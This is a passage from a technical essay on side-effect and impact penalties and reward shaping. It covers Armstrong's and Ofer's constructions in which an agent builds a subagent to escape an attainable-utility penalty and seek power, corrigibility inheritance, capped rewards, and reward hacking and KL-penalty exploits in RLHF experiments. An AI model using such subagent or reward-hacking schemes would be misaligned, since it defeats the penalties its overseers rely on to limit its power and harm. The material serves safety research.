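Suppose the vase-carrying robot opens a cupboard with ten more vases. It can now deliver eleven instead of one, so its excess ability is 10. It then fits its own arm with a device it can't remove, which locks the gripper after one delivery to the shelf. Its excess ability drops to 0, and so do the gain-only and symmetric penalties. The robot can still use the eleven vases in any way except to deliver more than one.

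Under a loss-only penalty with a fixed baseline, this device never helps the agent. Removing policies can't raise Vₖ, so it can't reduce the penalty. The subagent theorem rests on the same inequality, because a subagent that follows its own program in effect restricts what the pair could do, and restrictions make abilities look smaller than they are.

A subagent is a particularly good tool for self-restriction because it can adjust the agent's abilities up as well as down. In one of Armstrong's constructions, the agent helps the subagent cripple it until the agent can only do nothing or ask the subagent to promote one of the measured goals. The subagent is programmed to meet any such request by bringing that goal exactly up to its baseline value. Every x is then 0, so the symmetric penalty stays at zero under inaction, however powerful the subagent becomes. In practice, the agent does nothing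 rather than make a request.

This works only if, while the agent does nothing, the subagent doesn't push any measured goal above the baseline but can bring each goal up to the baseline on request. Armstrong expects a powerful subagent to meet both conditions when the goals are the kind used in attainable utility preservation. The first condition is harder to meet if the designer chooses goals that respond to almost any expansion by the agent, though such goals might also stop the agent from doing anything useful.

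In their review, Naiff and Goel accept the result with the caveat that the subagent must not be under the agent's control when it begins to act, because its actions would otherwise count as the agent's own. They also note that the subagent needs some restrictions for the agent to avoid a penalty for building it, but they think these restrictions are too loose to prevent a gain in power.

A commenter objected that what an agent can achieve may depend mostly on which subagents it could build. If a machine that pursues only one goal is easier to build than a general one, the agent at the baseline could build the right specialist for each measured goal. If it instead built a powerful general machine with other aims, it might lose all those opportunities at once and incur a large penalty. Armstrong answered that the subagent shares the agent's goal, which is the task reward minus a penalty based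 on the *first* agent's abilities. The subagent therefore has a reason to restore those abilities, by helping or weakening the first agent as required, but no reason to limit its own. This answers the objection only if the subagent can make up for the lost opportunities, and nobody in the exchange worked out an example in which it would have to.

### Turner's revised penalty

Turner's post on scaling attainable utility preservation, published the same month, tries to close these loopholes by changing the penalty in four steps. It starts from a version with one measured goal:

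λ × |Q(action) − Q(nothing)| ÷ Q(nothing)

Q is the reward the agent could collect for the measured goal after taking the action or doing nothing. That goal might be survival, with a reward of 1 for every turn the agent is switched on. The ability to survive is a fair proxy for power, but a clever agent could build a machine that watches the agent and steps in whenever the agent tries to survive longer than it originally could. The agent's measured ability to survive would stay the same while its ability to do everything else rose.

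Turner's first change is to base the penalty on the agent's ability to earn its own task reward, R, which is usually what an agent wants power for. The agent actually maximizes R minus the penalty, but it can never earn more of that than of R alone, so limiting its ability to earn R also limits how much it can earn after the penalty.

This is also meant to rule out Armstrong's tricks. The reward that the agent and subagent actually earn together can't exceed the agent's measured ability, so a subagent that limits this ability also limits the reward it was built to earn.

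**Future reward only.** In the formula above, Q includes the reward for the current turn, so the formula penalizes the agent simply for being rewarded. Turner's second change is to compare only the reward the agent could get from the next state onwards. The agent can then take any immediate reward without penalty, provided this doesn't increase the reward it could get later. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if grabbing immediate reward is safe.

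Dividing by Q(nothing) makes the penalty shrink as the agent grows more powerful. Turner instead divides by V(now) − Q(nothing), the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing this turn.

The difference is large for an agent that plans far ahead. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent takes a step towards a distant reward. Waiting one turn would lower its prospects by 1%, so the original formula gives a penalty of about 0.01λ. The new scale compares the improvement with the loss from waiting, which is almost the same quantity, so the penalty is about 1.01λ. The new scale also helps with shutdown, because it avoids the near-zero penalty that the original formula gives for preventing shutdown when the agent could still do so a turn later.

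If the agent would lose nothing by waiting, the denominator is zero, and Turner's rule is that the agent should then do nothing.

**Gains only.** Turner also stopped penalizing losses. With R as the measured goal, the agent already has a reason not to lose ability, and many cautious plans involve giving some up. The agent also shouldn't pay a penalty for using up an opportunity that comes only once. The final penalty is

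λ × max(V(after action) − V(after nothing), 0) ÷ (V(now) − Q(nothing))

where every V and Q refers to R. Turner's last change thus removed the half of the symmetric penalty that Armstrong had shown to survive subagents. It kept the half that doesn't.

### The off-switch check

Turner tested the final penalty formula in the off-switch gridworld from the earlier experiments. A simple agent disabled the switch and finished the level whenever λ was at most 1 under the original penalty, but only when λ was at most 0.125 under the final one.

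The lower threshold, an apparent eightfold improvement, may come mostly from penalizing progress. The revised penalty is about λ for each step of the best route before the level is finished, and zero for finishing it. If the route included about eight such steps, a level worth 1 would stop being worthwhile at around λ = 0.125. A harmless task with the same length and reward would stop being worthwhile at the same λ. The off-switch world can't show whether the penalty deters disabling the switch more than it deters harmless tasks, because the only way to finish the level is to disable the switch.

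Krakovna raised a related objection in the forum discussion, arguing that the reward and the penalty now directly oppose each other because they depend on the same ability. As λ falls, the agent may switch straight from doing nothing to maximizing its reward. Krakovna proposed testing the penalty in a world with three possible outcomes: the agent puts a strawberry on a plate, it does so while taking over the world, or it does nothing. A good penalty should produce the first outcome at some λ.

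Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, doubted that the underlying idea was coherent. Turner had described it as optimizing an objective without becoming more able to optimize it. Shah replied that optimizing over time mostly means getting into a better position to succeed later, so an agent that avoids this can take immediate rewards and little else. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who must make many paperclips without raising production capacity, but who can still plan ahead and deal with problems. Shah thought the example worked only because "production capacity" was already a familiar idea, and even then he wasn't sure whether repairing a machine, lengthening the working day or finding better steel would count as raising it.

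Researchers also disagreed about whose abilities matter. A penalty on the agent's ability to earn R protects people only if the threat comes from the agent's power. Krakovna imagined an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. If the resulting pandemic doesn't help the AI design more viruses, the revised penalty is zero. The same penalty could discourage the AI from reading a biology textbook, because that would make it better at its job. Measuring the agent's ability to achieve random goals, as in the original experiments, would be more likely to register the damage.

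Turner accepted that the revised penalty is unsuitable for preventing ordinary side effects and that the existing equations don't work as well as hoped. Its narrower purpose was to stop a superintelligent system from seeking power, based on the conjecture that badly chosen goals lead to catastrophe mainly through power-seeking. Krakovna wasn't convinced of the conjecture, and the pandemic is a case where it would fail. Turner also agreed that the penalty hadn't been thoroughly validated, and reports only one experiment for it, the off-switch check.

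### A subagent that wastes one turn

The revised penalty still compares the agent's action with a single turn of inaction. A commenter, Ofer, found a way to exploit this, and Armstrong explained it in an exchange that Turner added to the post.

Once the subagent exists, the agent does nothing and the penalty is zero, as before. The agent only has to avoid a penalty while building it. Suppose construction takes five turns. The agent programs the subagent to behave differently depending on when it is finished:

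- If the agent finishes it on turn 5, the subagent restrains the agent for one turn, wasting turn 6, and starts earning R on turn 7.
- If the agent pauses once and finishes it on turn 6, the subagent also starts earning R on turn 7.

At every stage of construction, the agent's prospects are the same whether it carries on or pauses, so the numerator is zero and there is no penalty. Once built, the subagent can pursue R with as much power as it can get. The earlier argument that a subagent can't keep the measured ability low without also keeping its own reward low doesn't apply here, because the subagent never keeps that ability low and only has to ensure that one turn of inaction makes no difference.

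Building the subagent has to be close to the best plan for earning R, but some other plan, such as taking power directly, must be slightly better. The agent would incur a penalty of about λ for each step of that plan, so it prefers to build the subagent. If building the subagent were exactly the best plan, pausing would be equally good, the denominator would also be zero, and Turner's rule would make the agent do nothing.

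Armstrong added that the fundamental issue is the agent's freedom to restrict its own future actions, because this lets it redefine the ability that the penalty measures. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive to do this. Turner also conceded that the problem had survived all the other improvements, which was some evidence, though not strong, that it's harder than the earlier ones. Turner still expected it to be fixable, because earlier objections to attainable utility preservation usually had been, but the post doesn't contain a fix.

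### Requiring subagents to inherit the restraint

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) instead requires every subagent to follow the same rules as the agent. The agent's reward has five parts: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain in task reward can make up for breaking a safety rule.

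Like attainable utility preservation, the impact term uses absolute differences, but it compares the expected values of chosen features of the world before and after an action. It doesn't take a maximum over the agent's own policies, so the agent can't shrink it just by restricting what it can do later. The guarantee about subagents, however, depends on a separate assumption that the agent has an explicit command for starting a new agent, which the framework defines so that the new agent receives the same five-part reward. Under this assumption, Nayebi proves a bound on the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, even if it has learned its rewards imperfectly.

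Armstrong's subagents have the same goal as the agent that built them, but they escape the penalty in that goal because it still refers to the first agent. The inherited penalty would have to apply to each new agent's own conduct. The inheritance rule would also have to cover everything that works as a subagent. A program that starts another program through a known command is easy to identify, but a robot that assembles a machine from scrap uses only ordinary movements, and Armstrong regards detecting subagents in general as a hard problem.

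Nayebi also considers an attacker who overwrites the inherited values. No algorithm can decide, for every altered agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules, because such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, and Nayebi proves that an auditor could do it without seeing the agent's private details. But a subagent that breaks the rules only after those steps would pass the check.

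## Capped penalties and capped rewards

A designer can cap the penalty, the reward or the harm itself. Let P be the uncapped penalty. Assume for now that P measures harm accurately, and that doing nothing has zero reward and zero penalty. The option the agent picks must do at least as well as doing nothing, which limits the harm.

| Cap | What the agent maximizes | Most harm the chosen option can do |
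|---|---|---|
| None | R − λP | R/λ |
| On the penalty, at C | R − λ × min(P, C) | R/λ while R is below λC, then no limit |
| On the reward, at B | min(R, B) − λP | B/λ |
| On the harm, at ε | R, among options with P ≤ ε | ε |

A more capable agent can usually reach larger rewards. If the penalty is capped, a large enough reward removes the limit on harm. Capping the reward or the harm instead keeps the limit where the designer set it.

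### One vase or a hundred

Unreachability is already at its maximum of 1 after one irreversible act. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld where a box stands between the agent and a goal. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right. It could push the box back from there, but would then be standing on the other side of it. The agent can't restore the exact starting state after either push, so unreachability is 1 on both routes.

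Suppose the agent moves the box on its first step, and the routes take five and seven steps. With the starting-state baseline and no discounting, the short route is worth 45 − 5λ and the safe route 43 − 7λ. The short route is better at every λ, and raising λ widens the gap, so a high λ can at most stop the agent from moving the box at all.

In the experiment, scores ran from 0 for the unsafe route to 1 for the safe one. Unreachability scored 0 under all three baselines, no better than having no penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored close to 1, because pushing the box into the corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it to the right.

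The cap helped in one case. In the sushi world with the starting-state baseline, the other two penalties made the agent take the dish away from the hungry person. The unreachability penalty didn't, because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did. The penalty therefore stayed at its cap of 1, and a constant penalty can't affect the agent's choices. For the same reason, it wouldn't have stopped the agent from damaging the restaurant.

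Relative reachability also has a maximum of 1, and in some worlds it approaches that quickly. In a room with 100 vases, each combination of whole and broken vases is a state if we ignore the robot's position. Each broken vase halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so after k vases break, the undiscounted penalty is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The last column of the table shows the penalty if the designer instead measures one goal per vase, keeping that vase whole, and averages the losses.

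| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | One goal per vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | just under 1 | 1 |

Breaking the eleventh vase adds less than 0.0005 to relative reachability but 0.01 to the average over single vases. All three penalties have the same cap, but they differ in how many vases are left to break when the agent gets near it.

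### Passing through the cap

Suppose the penalty is the number of broken vases, capped at 1, and λ is 10. A robot can carry its load carefully or take a shortcut that breaks one vase. An upgrade then makes it fast and strong enough to drive straight through the whole collection.

| Plan | Reward | Vases broken | Capped score | Uncapped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Short cut | 8 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
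| Straight through | 20 | 100 | 10 | −980 |

The robot is careful under both penalties before the upgrade, but afterwards it breaks everything if the penalty is capped. The capped penalty is at most λC = 10, so any plan worth more than 15 beats the careful one, however much the plan breaks.

The problem is worse if the task can't be done without breaking at least one vase. A plan that breaks one vase and earns a reward of 16 scores 6, while a plan that breaks a hundred and earns 16.1 scores 6.1, so the robot breaks 99 more vases for an extra 0.1 of reward.

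Capping a loss-only penalty keeps it monotone, so the subagent theorem still applies and the joint penalty of the agent and its subagent can't exceed the agent's own. But once the agent's penalty reaches the cap C, this bound adds nothing, because the joint penalty can't exceed C whether the pair has broken one vase or all of them. More loss never lowers a monotone penalty, but the penalty must keep rising to deter further loss.

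George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) describes the same problem in human punishments. Stigler points out that a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. He writes, "Marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence." The expected punishment has to grow with the expected gain, so that a larger offence never brings a larger net profit.

Punishments also stop rising when offenders run out of money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Such people take too many risks and too little care. Suppose a $2,000 precaution would cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. It would reduce expected harm by $5,000 but this person's expected payments by only $1,500, so they wouldn't take it.

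Shavell shows that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where anyone who takes proper care owes nothing. Taking the precaution would then save the same person the whole expected payment of $3,000, which is more than the precaution costs. A sharp threshold can thus make a small maximum punishment deter more, provided a court can tell what proper care is.

### What a capped reward can and cannot do

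If no option can earn a reward above B, no reward can outweigh a capped penalty whose maximum, λC, is greater than B. But this also rules out every useful plan that reaches the cap. If the penalty is for making states unreachable, for example, a robot would never break an egg to make an omelette.

Capping the reward works better with a penalty that keeps growing with the harm. If B is the cap and λ is the weight on the penalty, the harm is then at most B/λ, whatever options the agent gains. The cap must apply to the total reward, since an agent that can earn up to 1 on every step can still keep collecting reward by repeating the same actions.

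The same inequality applies to training language models from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. They usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, here the model before this training. The policy with the highest reward after the penalty must do at least as well as the reference policy, whose divergence is zero. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the best policy's divergence is therefore at most B/β. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this order and uses it to justify capping the reward.

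With B = 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence is at most 10, which is about enough for the model to settle on an answer the original model would have given once in 22,000 tries. With β = 0.01, the bound rises to 100, which permits answers the original model would practically never have given. Without a cap there is no such bound, and a few answers with enormous mistaken scores may move the model far from the original.

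### Bounded rewards in training from human feedback

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of transforming the reward. In their main experiment, they used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. To measure real quality, they had another model, DeepSeek-V3, judge how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from.

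With the raw reward, the win rate rose at first, then collapsed once the reward-model score passed about 6. Asked for slides on chips in aerospace, the model then produced a string of phrases such as "fuse captivating cosmic threads". Capping the reward at 5 reduced the reward hacking, as did lowering the cap or raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1.

Their own method, called Preference As Reward (PAR), has a soft ceiling. It takes the amount d by which an answer outscores a reference answer and rewards the model with

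1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

averaged over several reference answers. An answer that outscores the reference by 1 earns 0.73, by 3 earns 0.95 and by 6 earns 0.998. Going from 3 to 6 would add 3 units of raw reward, but here it adds less than 0.05.

The table gives win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for answer length, after one pass through the training data. The starting model scores 50% by definition.

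| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, with a ceiling but no floor | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its ceiling rises with the running average, which goes up as the model learns to score higher. The shape below the ceiling matters too. Fu and colleagues also tried a bounded reward that grows slowly at first and fastest near the top, and the model again learned to hack it. That shape most strongly encourages the model to seek the highest scores, which are the least reliable. Over a second pass through the data, the win rate held steady with PAR but fell with the rescaled reward.

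Bounding the reward didn't raise the model's peak performance. With the raw reward, the best checkpoint from the same pass reached 70.5%, almost the same as PAR at the end. The bound mainly means developers don't have to stop training at the right moment, which is useful if they have no trustworthy measure of quality for identifying that moment.

Hacking can also happen below the ceiling. If a flattering but wrong answer gets a reward of 0.9 and an honest one gets 0.8, a ceiling of 1 still leaves the flattering answer ahead. In these experiments, the reward model's preferences stopped matching the judge's at a PAR reward of about 0.8, so the AI could still gain reward in the top fifth of the range, where the scores were unreliable.

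An expanded version of the paper covers more models and training methods, with mixed results. When the group trained Gemma2-9B with an older method, A2C, the win rate under the raw reward fell from about 50% to zero, and PAR prevented the collapse. They also trained Llama3.1-8B with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares them. The win rate fell from 68% to 52% under the raw reward. With PAR it still fell, but only to 62%. Qwen3-4B showed no lasting reward hacking, and its final win rate was slightly higher under the raw reward (84%) than with PAR (81%).

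GRPO may weaken the soft ceiling. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group has two answers that outscore the reference by 3 and by 6, their PAR rewards of 0.953 and 0.998 become −1 and +1, exactly as the raw rewards would. A hard ceiling at 3 would give both answers the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from the difference between them.

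But a hard ceiling also removes real differences between answers. Wang and colleagues tested ceilings in methods that steer a fixed model while it writes. With one of these, controlled decoding, the average reward was 2.95 without steering, 3.10 with the raw reward and 2.96 with a hard ceiling, so the ceiling eliminated nearly all the benefit of steering. With another method, the ceiling helped slightly, raising the average from 3.26 to 3.29. They attribute the losses to treating the best answers the same as merely acceptable ones.

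They also show that the best reward limited to the range from 0 to B gives B to every answer better than some threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold is the average quality of the steered model's answers. Suppose a model gives a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%, and these are worth 1 and 2 to the user. With β = 1, using those values as rewards raises the neutral answer's share only to 23%. Rewarding the slanted answer with 0 and the neutral one with 3 raises that share to 69% and the average value to 1.69. This average lies between the two answers' values, as the rule requires.

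In practice they use a smooth version of this threshold, which raised the average reward to 3.37 with controlled decoding. Its shape is much like PAR's, and it is steepest at the threshold for each prompt. However, the proof of optimality assumes that the reward model's scores are the user's true values, so only the choice of B protects against hacking.

### Limits compared with prices

The third kind of cap sets a limit on harm and lets the agent maximize reward within it. In the earlier factory example, each unit of air quality could be traded for one unit of output, and a penalty weight of 1.5 kept the air clean until a better machine tripled the output per unit of air quality. Under a limit of one unit of lost air quality, the factory gives up one unit with either machine, which is more than it gave up under the penalty before the upgrade but less than it gave up afterward.

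A limit on harm gives the agent no reason to cause less harm than the limit allows. If one plan earns 3 with no harm and another earns 3.1 with harm exactly at the limit, the agent picks the harmful plan. A limit can also be too rigid. For example, a ban on irreversible change would rule out the omelette. Because unreachability jumps to 1 after any irreversible change, no limit on it could allow a broken egg and still forbid a hundred broken vases.

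Developers usually enforce a limit by adjusting the penalty weight during training. After each step, they change λ by

step size × (measured harm − ε)

and never let it fall below zero. With a step size of 0.5 and a limit of 0.10, measured harm of 0.30 raises λ by 0.1. In the factory, λ would have to settle at 1 with the old machine and at 3 with the new one, and this rule would find both values. But it works only while somebody keeps measuring harm and updating the system. Once training stops, the weight no longer responds to new options.

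Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use limits wherever a requirement is not negotiable. One reason is that some solutions can't be reached with any fixed weight on harm. In their example, the system picks an angle x from 0° to 90°, with a task loss of cos x and harm of sin x. If harm may be at most 0.5, the best angle is 30°, where the loss is 0.87. No fixed weight makes the system stop between the two ends of the range. With a weight below 1, it goes to 90° and does harm of 1, and with a weight above 1, it goes to 0°, where it does no harm but the loss is 1.

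The example also shows why it matters whether a limit applies to every outcome or to the average. A system that chose 0° half the time and 90° the other half would have an average harm of 0.5 and an average loss of 0.5, which is lower than the loss at 30°. But it would do the maximum harm half the time. Most limits used in training language models apply to averages, so they may permit rare but serious harm.

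A weight is also harder to choose than a limit because it doesn't specify the result the designer wants. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable weight took seven training runs, while a method that adjusted the weight could do it in one. They add that a developer can relax a requirement by lowering a weight and make it look like ordinary tuning, whereas anyone can see that a limit has gone from 1% to 3%. They accept penalties for softer preferences, and they warn that a system may meet a limit on its training data but break it elsewhere.

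Several recent methods adjust the weight in this way. *SafeDojo* (2026) does so for models that control robots, on the grounds that a fixed penalty can leave high-reward behaviour attractive even when it exceeds the safety budget. *IR³* (2026) proposes capping the part of the reward that it attributes to hacking. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and calibrates a weight for choosing among its answers. This weight solves the problem with a limit on expected harm when the method picks the best of several complete answers, but is only a heuristic when the method steers the model word by word.

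### When the measurement is off

A limit is more sensitive than a fixed-weight penalty to a constant error in measuring harm. Suppose a scorer overstates the harm of every option by 0.16. With a fixed penalty weight λ, every option's score falls by an extra 0.16λ, so the agent's choice stays the same. With a limit of 0.20, the true harm can be at most 0.04, and a limit of 0.10 rules out every option. If the scorer instead understates harm by 0.16, a limit of 0.10 allows true harm of up to 0.26.

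*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) found this problem in a model that answers questions about images. Han set two limits of 10%, one on how often the model helped with harmful requests and one on how often it refused harmless ones, and used a small open model to score both. The scorer ranked answers well but overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so the model would have needed a true refusal rate of −6% to meet the limit. The weight on refusals therefore kept climbing, although the model was refusing under 3% of harmless requests. This pushed the model to refuse less, which worked against Han's aim of having it refuse harmful requests.

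Han adjusted the scores used for the limits with an increasing function fitted to labelled answers, which corrected their average but kept their order. The table gives the share of harmful prompts not used in training that the model helped with, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Harmful help |
|---|---|
| No limits | 8.9% |
| Limits with the raw scores | 7.6% |
| Limits with the corrected scores | 4.8% |

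Han also compared corrected limits with a fixed weight of 2 on harm. The fixed weight gave 9.7% and the limits 7.1%, even though the adjustable weight also ended up at about 2. With only one run of each, this is weak evidence that adjusting the weight helps in itself.

Separately, GRPO's normalization removed the effect of the penalty weight λ on harmful prompts. On these prompts, an answer with harm score p earns 1 − (1 + λ)p, so answers with scores of 0.2 and 0.6 earn 0.8 and 0.4 when λ is 0, and 0 and −2 when λ is 4. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which turns both pairs into +1 and −1. In runs with this fault, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, and the model still helped with 10.2% of harmful prompts, more than with no limits. Han's main results use a version that standardizes the reward and the penalty separately before applying λ.

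Even with corrected scores, the limit held only for prompts like those in training. On HADES, a set of attacks that hide the harmful request in optimized images, the corrected limits cut harmful help from 28.9% to 12.8%, still above 10%. The correction can also go out of date as the model changes. The scorer's error on refusals stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 throughout training, but its error on harm changed, so Han had to fit the correction to answers from a whole training run. A model that changes more than that one would need new labels.

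## Kullback–Leibler penalties and rare, extreme errors

Side-effect penalties compare what an agent could achieve in two states, whereas the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty on language models compares a model's behaviour with a reference policy's. The KL penalty averages over the model's own answers, so a model can make a very rare answer thousands of times more common and incur almost no penalty. The harm this does depends on how badly the reward model overrates rare answers and on whether the reference policy rules out the behaviour that developers want to prevent.

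### What the penalty measures

For two probability distributions P and Q over answers y, the KL divergence of P from Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y)/Q(y))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If the reference policy says "yes" to a question 90% of the time and the trained model says it 50% of the time, the trained model's divergence from the reference is 0.51 nats. Swapping the two gives 0.37 nats, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical, and infinite if P ever gives an answer that Q never gives.

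Training then maximizes

average reward − β × D(π‖π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the purpose as stopping the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. In practice, the training program adds up the penalty token by token, while the reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

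π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove it, take logarithms and solve for r(y), which gives β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × D(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

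Because of the exponential, a small change in β can have a large effect. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer once in a million tries, and the reward model scores it 1 point above every other answer. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the best policy gives that answer 2.2% of the time. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is e²⁰, and the best policy gives it 99.8% of the time.

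### Why a rare answer is cheap

Now suppose a model raises that answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred and scales down all its other answers evenly. The divergence is

0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

A model that handles a million prompts a day would go from giving this answer about once a day to 10,000 times a day. At β = 0.1, the penalty for this change is only 0.008. If the reward model overrates the answer by 1,000 points, the average reward rises by 10.

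Choosing a rarer answer hardly changes this, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the rarity, while the gain grows in proportion to the size of the reward model's error. If the reference model gave the answer once in a trillion tries, raising that to one in a hundred would add 0.22 nats of divergence, less than three times that for an answer a million times more common.

A model can also keep the penalty low by changing only a few tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers models that are trained without answer keys and rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own attempts. The reward depends only on the final answer, but every changed token adds to the penalty. The model therefore does best by giving the same short final answer in every attempt and leaving its long reasoning mostly unchanged.

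### Heavy and light tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when such errors make the penalty fail completely. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on the error's *tail*, which is how quickly the probability of an error above t shrinks as t grows. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if this probability eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential e⁻ᵃᵗ with a above zero, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Normal distributions are light-tailed, and power laws, such as a probability of 1/t³, are heavy-tailed.

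If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any ε above zero, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a divergence below ε. The penalized reward therefore has no upper limit, however large β is.

The proof raises the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these rewards is worth more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. Under a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. The table compares the divergence for c = 10 under a power law and under an exponential tail, where the probability of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ.

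| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Divergence, power law | Divergence, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.00 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.00 |

The average reward rises by at least about 10 in every row. Under the power law, the policy can achieve this with almost no KL penalty by relying on ever rarer and more extreme answers, but this doesn't work under the exponential tail.

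The argument carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. One can reweight whole texts in this way and then work out the token probabilities that produce the new distribution. If true value is light-tailed, a policy whose divergence is close to zero can't have a true value much above the reference policy's. The proxy reward can then grow without limit while true value stays close to the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

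Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value have the opposite effect. As β falls towards zero, the true value of the best policy grows without limit, provided true value has no upper bound. Suppose true value V and error X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best policy then raises the average of each by 1/β. At β = 0.5, true value rises by 2 and the proxy by 4. At β = 0.1, they rise by 10 and 20. Half of the proxy's gain is error, but weakening the penalty still increases true value.

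The same weakness appears without a KL penalty when a system picks at random among answers that score above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues find that as the threshold rises, the average true value returns to where it started if the errors are heavy-tailed, but grows if they are light-tailed and independent.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

"Catastrophic Goodhart" reports tests of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Each scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's on random strings, which were ambiguous. In a search for token strings that Starling rated highly, the best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but Llama would almost never write it. Using it 1% of the time would take 13.35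 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

These tests can't rule out heavy tails, because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Strictly, a model with a finite number of possible outputs can't have a heavy-tailed reward, so what matters in practice is whether the tail looks heavy over the range that training can reach. Even with a heavy tail, the theorem shows only that bad policies with a high penalized reward exist, and training may find other policies instead.

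Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of true value. Without independence, even light-tailed errors can limit how far selecting for high scores raises true value. In one of their examples, true value follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The reward model makes no error on answers worth more than 1 or less than −1, but its errors on the mediocre answers in between are normal with variance 4. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Yet almost all of the highest scores go to mediocre answers, so selecting for higher scores never raises true value above about 1. A bounded reward would prevent the problem caused by heavy tails but not this one.

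Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately produced heavy-tailed rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on scores from a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. In one version, they raised the training reward to the eighth power and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of the answers, but a reward of 3 becomes 6,561 while a reward of 1 stays at 1. As the model moved away from the reference policy, its training reward generally kept rising, while the evaluator's score rose and then collapsed. When they used Rényi divergence, a measure related to KL that penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily, the evaluator's score levelled off instead of collapsing. But both penalties had the same weight, and the Rényi divergences they used are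 never smaller than KL, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

A second experiment trained a model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by sending it raw tokens without the prompt. The rewards had a heavier upper tail under the KL penalty than under Rényi divergence, and the score from a separate reward model again rose and then fell. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed on ordinary text and still give extreme scores to a model trained to find them.

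### How true reward rose and fell

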